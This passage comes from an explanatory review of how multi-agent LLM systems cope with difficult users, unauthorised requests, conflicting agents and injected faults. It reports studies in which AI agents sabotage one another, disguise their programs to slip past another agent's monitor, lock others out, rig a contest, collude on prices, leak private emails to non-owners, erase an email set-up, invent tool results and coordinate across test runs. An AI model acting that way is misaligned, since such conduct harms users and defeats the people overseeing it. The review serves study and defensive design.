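| MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| MultiWOZ | Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MultiWOZ | Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| MultiWOZ | Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
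| τ-bench | GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| τ-bench | GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| τ-bench | Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| τ-bench | Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| τ-bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Averaged over the ten rows, digressions lowered success by 10.7 percentage points, incomplete messages by 6.7, unavailable services by 4.9 and impatience by 4.4. Shim and colleagues report the loss from digressions as 29.1% because they divide each drop by the model's score with a cooperative user. This makes the losses of weak models look larger. For example, GPT-4.1-nano lost 13.8 points on MultiWOZ, which was 58.5% of its score with a cooperative user. Differences of two or three points between individual entries could be due to chance.

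Each behavior caused different failures. When users requested an unavailable service, several models repeatedly fetched the same tool documentation, and GPT-4.1-nano often used up its 30 steps this way. Qwen3-235B avoided this loop but invented results for tools it had never called.

Agents were more likely to leave out the booking when they had to respond to digressions. If they ignored a digression, the user complained, which also used up steps. Every model apologized much more to impatient users. In these tests, apologizing delayed the booking and could provoke another outburst, though it might calm a real person.

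Incomplete messages led agents to call tools with made-up input fields. This happened mostly on MultiWOZ, where agents had to look up each tool's documentation, and almost never on τ-bench, where they had the documentation from the start. A designer can therefore prevent some of these errors by providing the documentation from the start, without changing the model.

On MultiWOZ, each behavior alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate by less than five percentage points, but combinations did more harm. Digressions together with incomplete messages lowered it from 92.7% to 76.1%, a drop about twice the sum of the two separate losses. When the researchers only instructed an ordinary simulator to behave in both ways, the agent still succeeded 87.6% of the time. Telling a simulator to be difficult may therefore make the test too easy. All five models are old by late 2026, so how they failed is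 probably more informative than how much their success rates fell.

Impatience may matter more in spoken conversation, where callers can interrupt. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks under ideal conditions and 26–38% in realistic calls with interruptions, background noise, accents and poor connections. Text agents that reason before they reply completed about 85%. Because the realistic calls combined these problems, the loss due to impatience alone remains unknown.

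Shim and colleagues also trained small models on successful conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and cooperative users, as a company might do to reduce its costs. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services and 73.0% of those who sent incomplete messages. Training on a mixture that included all four difficult types of user raised the last two rates to 85.7% and 78.4%, without lowering success with cooperative users (93.5%).

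Strouse and colleagues found a similar benefit in Overcooked when they added unskilled partners to an agent's training. But the difficult users in Shim and colleagues' training data came from the same simulator as those in the test, so their results don't show that the model would cope with a kind of difficult user absent from its training data.

### Knowing when to ask

An agent can't complete some tasks without asking the user a question. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 such tasks, set in a simulation of nine everyday apps. In some, the request is ambiguous, such as returning "the shirt" when the user has bought three. In others, the request is impossible because an item is out of stock. In a third type, the user wants to approve any purchase whose price has risen. The hardest 210 tasks combine two or three of these problems.

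The simulated user answers a fixed list of questions and tells the agent to decide for itself if it asks anything else. This lets the researchers record whether the agent asked everything it needed to. They checked 312 of the simulator's replies by hand and found four mistakes.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 48.6% of all the tasks and 35.7% of the combined ones. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. It completed 78.1% when it received the user's answers in advance and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. More than half of its failures therefore seem to come from not obtaining the answers or not using them properly.

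Agents asked all the necessary questions in the tasks they succeeded at, but only 37–40% of them in the tasks they failed, where fewer than half of their questions were relevant. They sometimes failed to notice that anything was unclear. At other times they noticed but made up the missing detail, or asked a question too vague for the user to answer.

Agents sometimes failed even after getting a good answer. Some followed the answer but forgot an earlier requirement. Others asked several questions at once and then applied the reply to the wrong one. Agents that asked more questions did not consistently do better.

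Agents also handle unclear requests less consistently. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of ordinary requests and 46% of ambiguous ones (a metric called pass^3).

### How later agents inherit a misreading

Suppose the travel service's front-desk agent proposes a Friday flight and one night in Lisbon, and the user hurriedly replies "make it 2". The user means two nights, but the agent interprets the reply as two travellers. It orders two seats from the flight agent and a one-night room for two from the hotel agent.

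The flight agent needs a name for the second passenger. It takes the user's brother from the saved travel companions instead of asking, and reserves two seats at €280 each. The hotel agent reserves a double room for €95. The payment agent pays the €655 total, which is within the user's €700 limit. A final checker compares the bookings with the front-desk agent's order and confirms that they match.

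The user now has a ticket nobody will use and nowhere to sleep on Saturday. Only the front-desk agent saw the words "make it 2". The other agents received a precise order with no hint of doubt, so five hotel agents voting on it would have booked the same room. The missing name was the last obvious sign of a problem, and the flight agent hid it by guessing a name.

One remedy is to forward the user's own words along with the order. The hotel agent might then read "make it 2" as two nights, notice that this conflicts with the order and ask. The second route for evidence in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' experiments similarly meant that an agent could compare a summary with its source. The final checker also needs the original message, because comparing the bookings with an order that already contains the misreading can't reveal it.

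The front-desk agent could also have asked "Two nights or two people?" before ordering anything. If p is the chance that it has misread the message, L the loss this would cause, r the chance that a question would resolve the matter and c the cost of bothering the user, asking is worthwhile when

p × r × L > c.

If an agent has a 20% chance of misreading a request, the mistake would cost €280, and a question has a 50% chance of preventing it, asking is worth €28 on average. The agent should ask even if the interruption is as bad for the user as losing €2. For a choice between two seats that differ by €5 in value to the user, the same question is worth only €0.50, so the agent should choose one itself.

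Estimating p is difficult. An agent that sees only one meaning puts p near zero and never asks. A service could have two agents interpret the message separately and ask the user if they disagree. This helps only when the agents don't misread the message in the same way.

### Requests from the wrong person

A clear request can come from someone who has no right to make it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this in February 2026 with agents that had email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own computers. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and each had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and the paper describes eleven cases.

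The agents tended to comply with anyone whose request did not look harmful, whether or not that person had the right to make it. In one case, an agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. In another, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when someone asked for it directly, but later sent the same person the whole email, which contained that number and the owner's bank details.

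One person's request can also harm another. A researcher who had told an agent a secret asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it erased its whole local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the email software, and the message was still on the provider's server. The agent had asked for confirmation before erasing the set-up, but it asked the researcher instead of the owner, who would have to repair the damage.

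These cases prove that such failures occur but don't show how often. The researchers were looking for failures and gave the agents unusually broad powers. They also let untrusted people contact the agents, which the developers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, had advised against. A travel service can't follow that advice, because it has to accept messages from the public.

Multiple agents make the problem worse if they don't pass on the identity of the person asking. For example, if the account holder's brother asks for a refund to a new card and the front-desk agent forwards the request, the payment agent sees only an instruction from an agent it normally obeys, so it has no reason to check who made the original request.

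### Confirming, checking permission and handing over

A confirmation before an irreversible step gives the user a last chance to catch a mistake, if it includes the detail that is wrong. In the Lisbon booking, "Shall I pay €655?" would not reveal the misreading, since the amount is within the limit, but "Two travellers, one night, leaving Saturday?" probably would. Confirmation also helps with actions that nobody requested. Sierra reports that many models complete the right steps in its banking tasks and then add extra ones without permission, such as opening a fraud dispute for a customer who only needed a new card.

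Asking for confirmation before every small step would annoy users and might teach them to approve without reading. A service can reserve confirmations for payments, cancellations, deletions and the release of private data. The request must also go to the person who has the right to decide. That would have saved the owner's email set-up in *Agents of Chaos*.

Automatic checks can take over some of this work, but they need the right information. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations and found that agents made a forbidden change to the database in 11.1% of those without extra checks. Adding steps to verify an action, correct it or stop safely did not significantly reduce this rate. Im suggests that the summary given to these checks may be the reason, because it left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity,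 which led the checks to reject valid requests.

In one part of the study, a simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes by comparing whether a change should have occurred with whether one did. A language model acting as judge approved at least 10 of them. The rule requires knowing in advance whether a change should occur, which is easier in a benchmark than with a live customer.

The service can handle the brother's request by keeping a record of what each person may ask for. The record might let the account holder book, pay and cancel, let a travel companion see the itinerary, and allow strangers nothing. The service has to link these permissions to a verified login, because anyone can copy a display name. It also has to attach the verified identity to every message that passes the request along. Software outside the language model should enforce the permissions, so that a persuasive message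 can't change them.

Identity checks can also shut out people who are entitled to ask. In Sierra's voice tests, these checks were the most common point of failure, because an agent that misheard one letter of a name or email address could not go on to help the caller. A service therefore needs another way for people to prove who they are, such as a link sent to the phone number on the account.

When none of this works, an agent can hand the conversation to a person. Suppose an agent would handle 80% of requests correctly. If it hands over half of those it would get wrong and a tenth of those it would get right, staff receive 18% of all requests, and the agent gets 10% of all requests wrong instead of 20%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the agent can identify the requests it would get wrong.

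There is little evidence on how well agents recognize when to hand over to a human or defer to their owners. Shim and colleagues found that agents handed over far too often when users were difficult, so they left out the eight τ-bench scenarios in which handing over was correct. Sierra observed that when a customer became frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched for the company's rules on handing over, while weaker models carried on with their original plan. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could not reliably recognize when to defer to their owners.

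The person who takes over also needs the user's original messages, because a staff member who sees only an order for two travellers and one night will inherit the agents' misreading.

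## Agents with incompatible instructions, and limits on each agent's power

An agent can do exactly what an authorised user asked and still disrupt the agents around it. Suppose a couple share an account with the travel service. One tells an agent to book the Lisbon flight for Thursday, and the other tells a second agent to book it for Friday. Each agent finds the flight booked for the wrong day and changes it. Neither agent is faulty, but they could keep rebooking until the fees exceed the fare.

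### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that set up this kind of conflict between three copies of the same Claude model, based on behavior the researchers had seen in actual use. Each copy had its own virtual machine and was assigned to convert the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, from Python to another language. Each had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

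The agents soon came across one another's changes. Whichever model they ran on, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although each was only following its own instructions. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others' work. Some wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and some disguised these programs to keep them running. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. In many episodes, an agent eventually cut off the others' access to the machine.

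The mistaken suspicion reinforced itself because an agent that shuts down another's program to protect its own work looks just like a saboteur. Each defensive step therefore gave the others new evidence of hostility.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
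- No settlement: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents realized that their instructions conflicted, removed their sabotage programs, left written apologies and asked a human to step in.

The 98% figure reflects only how the episodes ended. Agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching a truce, and those episodes still count as truces. In a working business, the backend might have been out of service before the truce.

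A truce can also fail the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions. The users had never agreed that performance should decide, and one of them might have wanted Go because the rest of the team could maintain it.

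Every episode used three copies of one model, so the results don't show how Mythos 5 would fare against a more aggressive model. A truce needs every agent's agreement, so one agent that keeps fighting can prevent it.

### Whether more capable models cooperate better

Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating. Its results only partly support this. Mythos 5 reached far more truces than the older models, but its skill also made it better at locking others out along the way.

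*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put ten copies of a model in a group where helping another agent had no downside for the helper. OpenAI's o3 cooperated less than the less capable o3-mini. Groups running on o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for o3-mini. Across eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

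*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models. Anthropic's most capable models cooperated 30 percentage points more often than its cheapest ones. But OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini betrayed its partners 33 times more often than the earlier GPT-4o Mini. That ratio implies that the older model did so in at most about 3% of cases. An organisation that upgrades its agents therefore can't assume that the new ones will treat other agents as the old ones did, even if they are better at everything else.

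Newer models seem better at making rules and keeping them. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had separate tasks and deadlines but shared one machine for running their programs. They bid for time on it with a limited budget of credits and could negotiate in private. The study covered eight models and more than 1,500 records of agents' behavior. When agents could remember earlier tasks, those running on recent models made lasting arrangements, such as taking turns, and sometimes gave up an advantage to honor them. One agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Older and cheaper models relied more on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first.

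Some of these arrangements were unfair to outside agents. Kumar and colleagues found coalitions whose members gave one another time on the machine even when an outsider had an equally good claim to it.

Cooperation between agents can also harm people. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could message one another privately, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because full competition would also bring prices together, close to the wholesale price. Customers overpay when the shared price stays well above that level. This group would pass a test that checked only for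 conflict between agents.

### Limits that hold whatever an agent intends

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the software accepted commands only from the agent whose turn it was, so no agent could take control of the machine during another's turn. Limits like this work even when nobody knows whether an agent is mistaken, malicious or acting for a different user.

Two government-backed documents from 2026 recommend many such limits. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote one for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the other, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with agencies including the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on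 1 May (CISA, 2026). Neither document tests the measures it recommends.

The most basic measure is to give each agent only the access its task requires. In the migration experiment, agents could disable one another's accounts because they had administrator rights. Without those rights, any agent with permission to install a new backend could still have replaced another agent's version. Unlike Paliskara and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with a checkout rule, Anthropic did not repeat its experiment with narrower permissions, so nobody knows how much this would have helped.

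Narrow permissions also limit the harm that an overly obedient agent can do. The joint guidance describes an agent that installs security updates and can change any file. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the records that investigators would need after an attack. If the agent could change only the software it updates, it would be unable to delete those records. However, it would also be unable to fix an unexpected problem elsewhere on the computer.

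Even a narrow permission can go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that takes several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again before every commitment prevents this but adds a delay each time. Limits also need to cover totals, whereas the payment agent's €700 limit applied only to single charges.

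### Separate workspaces and shared files

Agents can avoid overwriting one another's work if each has its own copy of the files and merges its changes later, but those changes can conflict. Anthropic used this arrangement when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. In groups of 80, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared version but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

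Merging is harder when the agents' instructions conflict. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) examines programmers who each send an agent to change the same code, without the agents knowing about one another. In one example, two users want different options added to a command, and both agents put their option in the same position. Each change works alone, but the combined program needs a separate position for each option, which software that merges text line by line can't determine. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that synchronising files doesn't synchronise the assumptions behind them. One agent may be planning from an old version of the code while another tests a new one.

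Agents can find some of these conflicts earlier by announcing their plans before they start. *MPAC* (2026) demonstrates a protocol for this with two agents that intend to edit the same files, one to repair a security flaw and the other to reorganise the code. The software reports the overlap, and both agents independently propose doing the security repair first. Each agent typically sends or receives 10 to 15 messages. This conflict is easy to resolve because both users could get what they wanted if one waited. The migration agents could not have resolved their conflict by taking turns. Separate workspaces would have let all three finish their versions, and a person could then have chosen which one to put into service.

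Locks are another way to protect shared files. An agent locks a file before changing it, and other agents must wait until it releases the lock. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how agents at Cursor, a company that makes coding software, claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two from claiming the same one. Some agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without taking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. According to Cursor, giving the agents more instructions about locks did not help.

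Ordinary software can do some of this work for the agents by refusing any change from an agent that doesn't hold the lock, and by making the lock expire if its holder crashes or fails to release it. Kumar and colleagues similarly capped how long an agent could use the machine in one turn. If the expiry time is too short, though, an agent may lose the lock while it is still working.

Cursor instead let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The agent then had to read the new version and try again. Lin found this simpler and more reliable, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then split them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. Hundreds of workers could add to the same code with few conflicts. Cursor changed both the locking and the division of labor,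 so its account can't show how much each change helped. Its agents were also all working on the same project. A lock on the migration backend would have prevented simultaneous changes, but the agents could still have taken turns replacing one another's versions.

### Slowing, stopping and undoing

Reid and colleagues and the joint guidance recommend several more limits that are common in other software, but report no tests of them on groups of agents.

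A rate limit caps how often an agent can act. It would have contained the flood of job requests in Anthropic's queue experiment, but it also slows an agent that needs to act quickly, such as one rebooking passengers after a cancelled flight. An agent and any helpers it starts have to share one limit. Otherwise, an agent that may send 60 requests per minute could start 20 helpers with the same allowance, and the group could send 1,260 per minute.

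A time limit on the agent itself stops work that would otherwise never end, including work by helpers that outlast the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an agent should also shut down its helpers, with a time limit in case this fails. Any fixed limit will sometimes interrupt slow but useful work. It also ends a conflict without settling it. In the migration experiment, a one-hour limit would have left the backend in whatever state the last agent had put it.

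An automatic cut-off, often called a circuit breaker, stops activity when a measurement passes a threshold. For example, the migration server could have blocked further changes after agents replaced the backend three times in ten minutes, without anyone having to determine which agent was right. The main drawback is false alarms. If a cut-off triggers by mistake in 1% of hours, a service that runs day and night will stop about seven times a month. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but allows more damage, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that good thresholds are hard to find.

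When these limits fail, the damage is smaller if someone can undo it. A server can save its state at regular intervals and return to the last good version, but this also discards any good work done since that save. If 20 agents share a server that saves once an hour, an immediate return to the last save loses half an hour of each agent's work on average, or ten agent-hours in total. *Code as Agent Harness* lists rollback among the mechanisms that shared code for agents still needs.

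Some actions, such as sending a passport number to a stranger, can't be undone. Others can be delayed until they are safe. The travel service could reserve a refundable room immediately but wait until the evening to pay for a non-refundable flight. This would give the couple time to notice that they disagree about the day, though the fare might rise in the meantime.

Some conflicts need a person to settle them, because the agents have no authority to choose between their users. If the three migration agents had each asked their own user which language to use, they would probably have received the same answers as before. They needed to ask someone responsible for the whole backend.

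People are also slow, and too many requests make their decisions worse. If 30 agents each ask for approval four times an hour, one reviewer has 30 seconds per request and no breaks. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers under such pressure start to approve requests automatically. They recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer, with agents slowing down or pausing when requests exceed it. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

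### Colleagues, partners and strangers

All these limits work only if somebody can enforce them, so Reid and colleagues classify systems by who governs the agents. The travel service has the most options when it runs its own flight and hotel agents, fewer when it deals with a hotel chain's agent under a contract, and the fewest when it finds an unfamiliar guesthouse's agent on the open internet.

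| Measure | One organisation's agents | Known partners | Strangers on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The organisation sets them for every agent | Each partner sets its own, within agreed rules | The organisation can restrict only its own agents |
| Cut-offs | The organisation can stop the whole system | A shared platform can slow or pause everyone | The organisation can stop only its own agents |
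| Undoing mistakes | Return to a saved state | Cooling-off periods and a process for disputes | Often impossible, so limit what each deal can cost |
| Monitoring | Full records of every agent | Shared records, if the agreement requires them | Records of its own side only |
| Testing | Test the whole system together | Joint tests, or simulated partners | Testers play hostile strangers |

The main change with known partners is that the service can no longer reverse an action alone. Once the hotel chain has accepted a booking and turned other guests away, the service needs the chain's consent to cancel. A cooling-off period keeps cancellation simple, but the chain has to hold the room without knowing whether the booking will stand.

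Partners also have less reason to apply some controls. A company earns more when its pricing agent colludes with its competitors, so it gains nothing by looking for collusion. Reid and colleagues recommend that the marketplace itself look for coordinated price changes, suspend the agents involved and require sellers to share monitoring data. These measures make supervising every price change slower and more expensive.

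No authority can impose such rules on agents run by unrelated organisations. An organisation can give its agent a narrow task and few powers, and treat everything the agent receives as untrustworthy. Alternatively, it can let the agent act more freely but deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. This second approach requires reliable ways to establish who runs an agent and how it has behaved. Reid and colleagues conclude that no widely trusted issuer of agent identities exists yet, and reputation scores remain easy to fake. For now, limiting an agent's powers is safer, although it rules out many of the tasks for which a flexible agent would be most useful.

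An organisation can also move from one column of the table to another without noticing. If a customer sends a personal agent to the travel service's chat window, a system that the service designed for people now includes an agent the service doesn't control.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and to extend the agents' powers gradually. They want system designers or operators, not the agents, to decide which actions need human approval. They also recommend that agents be unable to change their own permissions or edit the logs of their actions. Ordinary software can enforce these rules, so they don't rely on an agent's judgment.

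Some of their other recommendations do rely on it. Agents should stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but they often fail to notice that a request is unclear. The guidance also suggests requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. Approval from several agents adds little protection if they all run on the same model.

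## How robustness is measured

A designer can test whether a spending limit or an extra checker helps by deliberately disturbing the system with and without it and comparing the results. This is faster and safer than waiting for faults to occur. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues point out that many faults between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by watching a system in normal use.

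### Building a test

Suppose the travel service wants to know how well it copes with wrong dates. Its designer has to settle six things:

1. The disturbance: the hotel agent gives a check-in date that is one day late.
2. The rate: this happens in one reply out of five. Trying several rates also shows whether performance declines gradually or suddenly.
3. The place: the error enters the message from the hotel agent to the front-desk agent. If it entered the hotel's own database, a second hotel agent would repeat it.
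4. The baseline: the same requests, models and prompts, without the wrong dates.
5. The number of repeats: the service handles each request several times, both with and without the wrong dates.
6. The outcome: a trip succeeds if its dates, price and names match what the user wanted. The test also records the cost, the time taken and whether any agent noticed the error.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can add faults to messages between agents, calls to a language model and calls to tools. The software records runs with and without faults in the same format, so a designer can look for where they diverge. For now, the designer has to make this comparison manually.

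The choice of score can change which system looks better. Suppose two versions of a travel service, one without a checker and one with a checker, receive the same wrong dates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success when undisturbed | 90% | 76% |
| Success with wrong dates, no checker | 50% | 66% |
| Success with wrong dates and a checker | 78% | 70% |
| Performance drop with the checker | 12 points | 6 points |
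| Share of the loss recovered | 28/40 = 70% | 4/10 = 40% |

With the checker, A has the higher final score, while B has the smaller performance drop. A's checker also recovered a larger share of the loss, but A had lost four times as much. The final score measures what customers experience, so A is the better choice as long as its checker works. If the checker might fail, B's 66% looks safer than A's 50%. A small drop alone doesn't make a system good, since a system that always fails has a drop of zero.

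### How many runs are enough

If a system succeeds in 8 of 10 disturbed runs, its true success rate could be far from 80%. For an observed rate p in n independent runs, a standard 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For 8 successes in 10 runs, it extends from 49% to 94%. For 80 in 100 it narrows to 71–87%, and for 800 in 1,000 to 77–82%.

Comparing two systems takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 80% and 70%, a test needs about 290 runs of each system. Giving both systems the same requests usually reduces this number, because hard requests then affect both. Running one request 290 times reveals little about how the systems handle other requests.

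The runs must also be unable to influence one another, or the test has fewer independent runs than it appears to. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

### Fifteen faults in three systems

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of faults than most earlier studies. It injected 15 types, eight within a single agent and seven in how agents are set up, instructed or connected.

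| Area | Fault | What goes wrong | How the researchers inject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unworkable plan | The plan relies on a tool or subtask that doesn't exist | Rewriting |
| Planning | Critical information loss | The plan omits an essential detail | Rewriting |
| Memory | Memory loss | The agent forgets earlier messages | Rewriting |
| Memory | Context too long | The model sees only part of its input | Rewriting |
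| Reasoning | Hallucination | The agent invents or distorts facts | Rewriting |
| Action | Tool selection error | The agent uses an unsuitable tool | Rewriting |
| Action | Tool format error | The agent's request to a tool has invalid syntax | Rewriting |
| Action | Parameter error | The request is valid but contains a wrong value | Rewriting |
| Configuration | Role ambiguity | An agent's instructions give it conflicting roles | Prompt |
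| Configuration | Blind trust | An agent's instructions tell it to accept another's claims unchecked | Prompt |
| Instructions | Conflict | The user's request contradicts itself | Prompt |
| Instructions | Ambiguity | The user's request is vague | Prompt |
| Communication | Message cycle | Messages return to their sender | Routing |
| Communication | Message storm | The same message arrives many times | Routing |
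| Communication | Broadcast amplification | Messages go to unrelated agents | Routing |

Prompt faults change an agent's instructions or the user's request before the run begins. Rewriting changes an agent's output on its way to another agent or a tool. The language model GPT-5-mini writes the errors that need to sound plausible, while ordinary code deletes messages or breaks the syntax. Routing faults change where messages go and how often they arrive, but not their content.

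In one example, a user asks for a silk scarf and the injector changes the order to wool socks. The shop has no wool socks, so the agent buys a wool scarf and reports that it has ordered a scarf. The agent reacted to the error but didn't recover from it, and a plain success rate can't capture that difference.

The researchers therefore measured recovery in stages. Their main measure, the robustness score, is

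tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it.

They also recorded how often a system reacted to a fault, how often the reaction corrected it, and how often the task then succeeded. They sorted the reactions by whether they came from the system's structure (such as a retry), a fixed rule, the wording of a prompt, or the model's own reasoning. Four researchers worked out the types of reaction from some of the records, and GPT-5 labelled the rest. Its labels closely matched human ones on a separate sample.

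The three systems were MetaGPT, which wrote programs, Camel, which shopped on a simulated website, and Table-Critic, which answered questions about tables. Huang and colleagues had also tested MetaGPT and Camel. In Table-Critic, a judge checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for correction. The table below shows robustness scores in percent, with DeepSeek-V3 first and GPT-5 second. A dash means the researchers did not inject the fault into that system.

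| Fault | MetaGPT | Camel | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 44 / 56 | – | Both above 89 |
| Hallucination | 23 / 45 | 71 / 61 | – |
| Role ambiguity | 24 / 32 | 70 / 61 | 91 / 79 |
| Blind trust | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 71 / 6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 14 / 12 | 12 / 13 | 17 / 17 |
| Vague instructions | 0 / 2 | 2 / 5 | 22 / 41 |
| Communication faults | Both above 93 | – | – |

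Communication faults did little harm because MetaGPT's ordinary code removes duplicate and misdirected messages before they reach an agent. When plans lost information, MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes because its agents could look up the missing details in a shared pool of messages. Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%.

Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust every answer, then put errors into the answers. GPT-5 did much worse than DeepSeek-V3 in this test. GPT-5 obeyed and stopped checking, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction. Ignoring the instruction helped only because it was harmful, and the same habit would hurt a system with good instructions. Jia and colleagues recommend that agents stop or raise an alarm when instructions contradict the evidence. A designer can also prevent other agents and users from changing the judge's instructions.

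Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's higher scores to its loop of checking and correction. That is plausible, but the systems had different tasks, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments faulty agents harmed programming far more than other work. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of MetaGPT's structure from the effect of its task's difficulty.

The scores for vague instructions are also hard to interpret. If the injector replaces "sort by revenue, highest first" with "organise the data appropriately", an agent that can't ask the user for clarification can only guess the original request. A low score may then be due more to the task being impossible than to the system being fragile.

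With role ambiguity, Camel scored 70 using DeepSeek-V3 and 61 using GPT-5, which implies that it solved 58 tasks with each model. The GPT-5 score is lower because, without the fault, Camel had solved 95 tasks using GPT-5 and 83 using DeepSeek-V3.

Each task also ran only once per condition. Camel's retries corrected every tool error they caught, but only 68–82% of those tasks then succeeded. Chance or lasting damage from the errors could explain the other failures. Camel solves only about a third of its tasks even when undisturbed, so some tasks that succeeded once would probably fail on a second undisturbed run, and such a run would have shown how many.

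### Failures that nobody injected

Fault injection measures how much damage a fault does when it occurs, but not how often it occurs. A fault that affects one request in a thousand and makes every affected request fail lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points. A fault that affects one request in ten but makes only 7% of those fail lowers it by 0.7 points.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures that occur without any injection, using 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading an initial 150 records, which averaged over 15,000 lines, and grouped the failures they saw. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups.

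| Group | Share of all failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
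| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The four most frequent modes account for 53% of the failures. These overall shares mostly reflect three frameworks, AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev, which supplied 83% of the records. In a sample with 30 records from each framework, the three groups of failure modes accounted for 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% of failures, the same order as in the full set.

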